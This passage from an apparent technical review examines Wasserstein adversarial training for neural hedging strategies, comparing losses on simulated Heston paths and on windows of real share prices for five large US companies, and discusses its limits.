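| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 1.977 | 1.971 | 1.971 |
| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 | 1.947 |

With 5,000 paths, adversarial training cuts the loss by more than half, and the worst of the trained strategies improves from 10.62 to 3.60. With 100,000 paths, the difference is only 0.2% and could easily be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single trained strategy. For the Black-Scholes model, the improvement is only about 0.1% even with 5,000 paths.

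The best budget shrinks as the data grow. For attacks on prices alone in the Heston model, it falls from 0.3 with 5,000 paths to 0.01 with 100,000. He and colleagues explain that a small sample is further from the true distribution, so the strategy has to guard against larger shifts. This agrees with Gao's theory, in which the appropriate radius falls as the sample grows. It also means that the benefit is mostly protection against overfitting. Methods that prevent overfitting with less computation, such as penalizing large weights or stopping early, might achieve much of the same benefit and are the natural comparison.

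When the model is known, simulating more paths is also an alternative that needs little computation. Ordinary training on 20,000 paths gives a loss of 2.20, compared with 2.86 for adversarial training on 5,000. Adversarial training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, around 10 hours for 100,000 Heston paths on ordinary processors. It is therefore most attractive when additional data are expensive or impossible to get.

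Hedgers also worry that the market will not follow the model they trained on. He et al. built 100 variants of the Heston model by changing its parameters by up to 10% and found nearly the same pattern as in the table. Adversarial training also made the strategies more robust to attack, but raised their loss when there was no attack. A strategy trained with $\delta = 0.1$ had a loss of 1.980 without an attack and 4.316 under an attack with $\delta = 0.5$, compared with 1.928 and 8.075 for the ordinary strategy in their attack experiments.

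### Tests on real share prices

In the experiments on real prices, He and colleagues trained on paths simulated from affine diffusions, which they fitted to the share prices of five large American companies. One training set uses fixed parameters, estimated from the 250 days before 8 March 2020. The other draws the parameters at random from the range of estimates since 2008, a method from Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester's earlier work on robust hedging. The test period begins in March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets, so it differs sharply from the training period.

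The main text reports profits on one price path per company. Adversarial training helped on all five when the parameters were fixed, but with random parameters it helped on three and did slight harm on two. One path per company is very little evidence, and the appendix has a better test: 300 windows of 30 days, up to September 2021. The entropic losses, where lower is better, were:

| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
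|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters, ordinary | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Fixed parameters, adversarial | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| Random parameters, ordinary | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| Random parameters, adversarial | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.397 | 0.278 |

Adversarial training lowers the loss for every company by 8% to 42% when the parameters are fixed, but raises it slightly for every company when they are random. He and colleagues suggest that the old parameter ranges no longer matched the market and that adding them to adversarial training does more harm than good. That may be right, but the tables give conflicting evidence on whether random parameters help even in ordinary training. On the single paths, they do better than fixed parameters for all five companies, but on the windows they do better only for Microsoft.

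The adversarial results are averages over six settings of $\alpha$ and $\delta$, so they do not benefit from choosing the best setting on the test data. But the windows overlap heavily, the period has room for only about 13 separate windows of 30 trading days, and the five shares often moved together, so the results are not independent. The consistent improvement with fixed parameters is encouraging, and adversarial training did better in 73 of 75 comparisons on simulated data from the same diffusions. Tests on other periods and other assets would be needed to establish that it helps in real markets generally.

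### Which systems the experiments cover

So far, researchers have used the sensitivity formula to train only five classifiers of small colour photographs and hedging strategies whose networks have two hidden layers of 20 units for each trading date. They have used W-PGD more widely as an attack, including on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers.

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests two new methods for Wasserstein training on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters. It penalizes transport instead of fixing a budget, and its theory concerns powerful adversaries, for whom the inner maximization is nonconvex. Small-budget expansions are least reliable against such adversaries, so its experiments do not test the sensitivity formula. A control task would still suit the formula well, because a designer can often estimate how far a mass or a friction coefficient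 is likely to be from its nominal value, and could use that estimate to choose $\delta$ instead of tuning it on a validation set.
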